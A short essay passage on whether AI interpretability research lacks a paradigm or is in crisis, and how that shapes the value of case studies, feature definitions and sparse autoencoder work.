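Whether interpretability has no paradigm yet or has one in crisis affects how people judge particular projects. If it has no paradigm, a striking case study is valuable because nobody yet knows which facts matter. Biologists, physicists and engineers may then be rival schools, one of which will eventually set the standard for the others. If the field is in crisis, another case study made with the old tools is less valuable, and work on defining a feature is more valuable. Lindsey's team and Sharkey agree that the present concepts are inadequate, so on either view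 a researcher about to spend six months on a slightly better sparse autoencoder has reason to hesitate.
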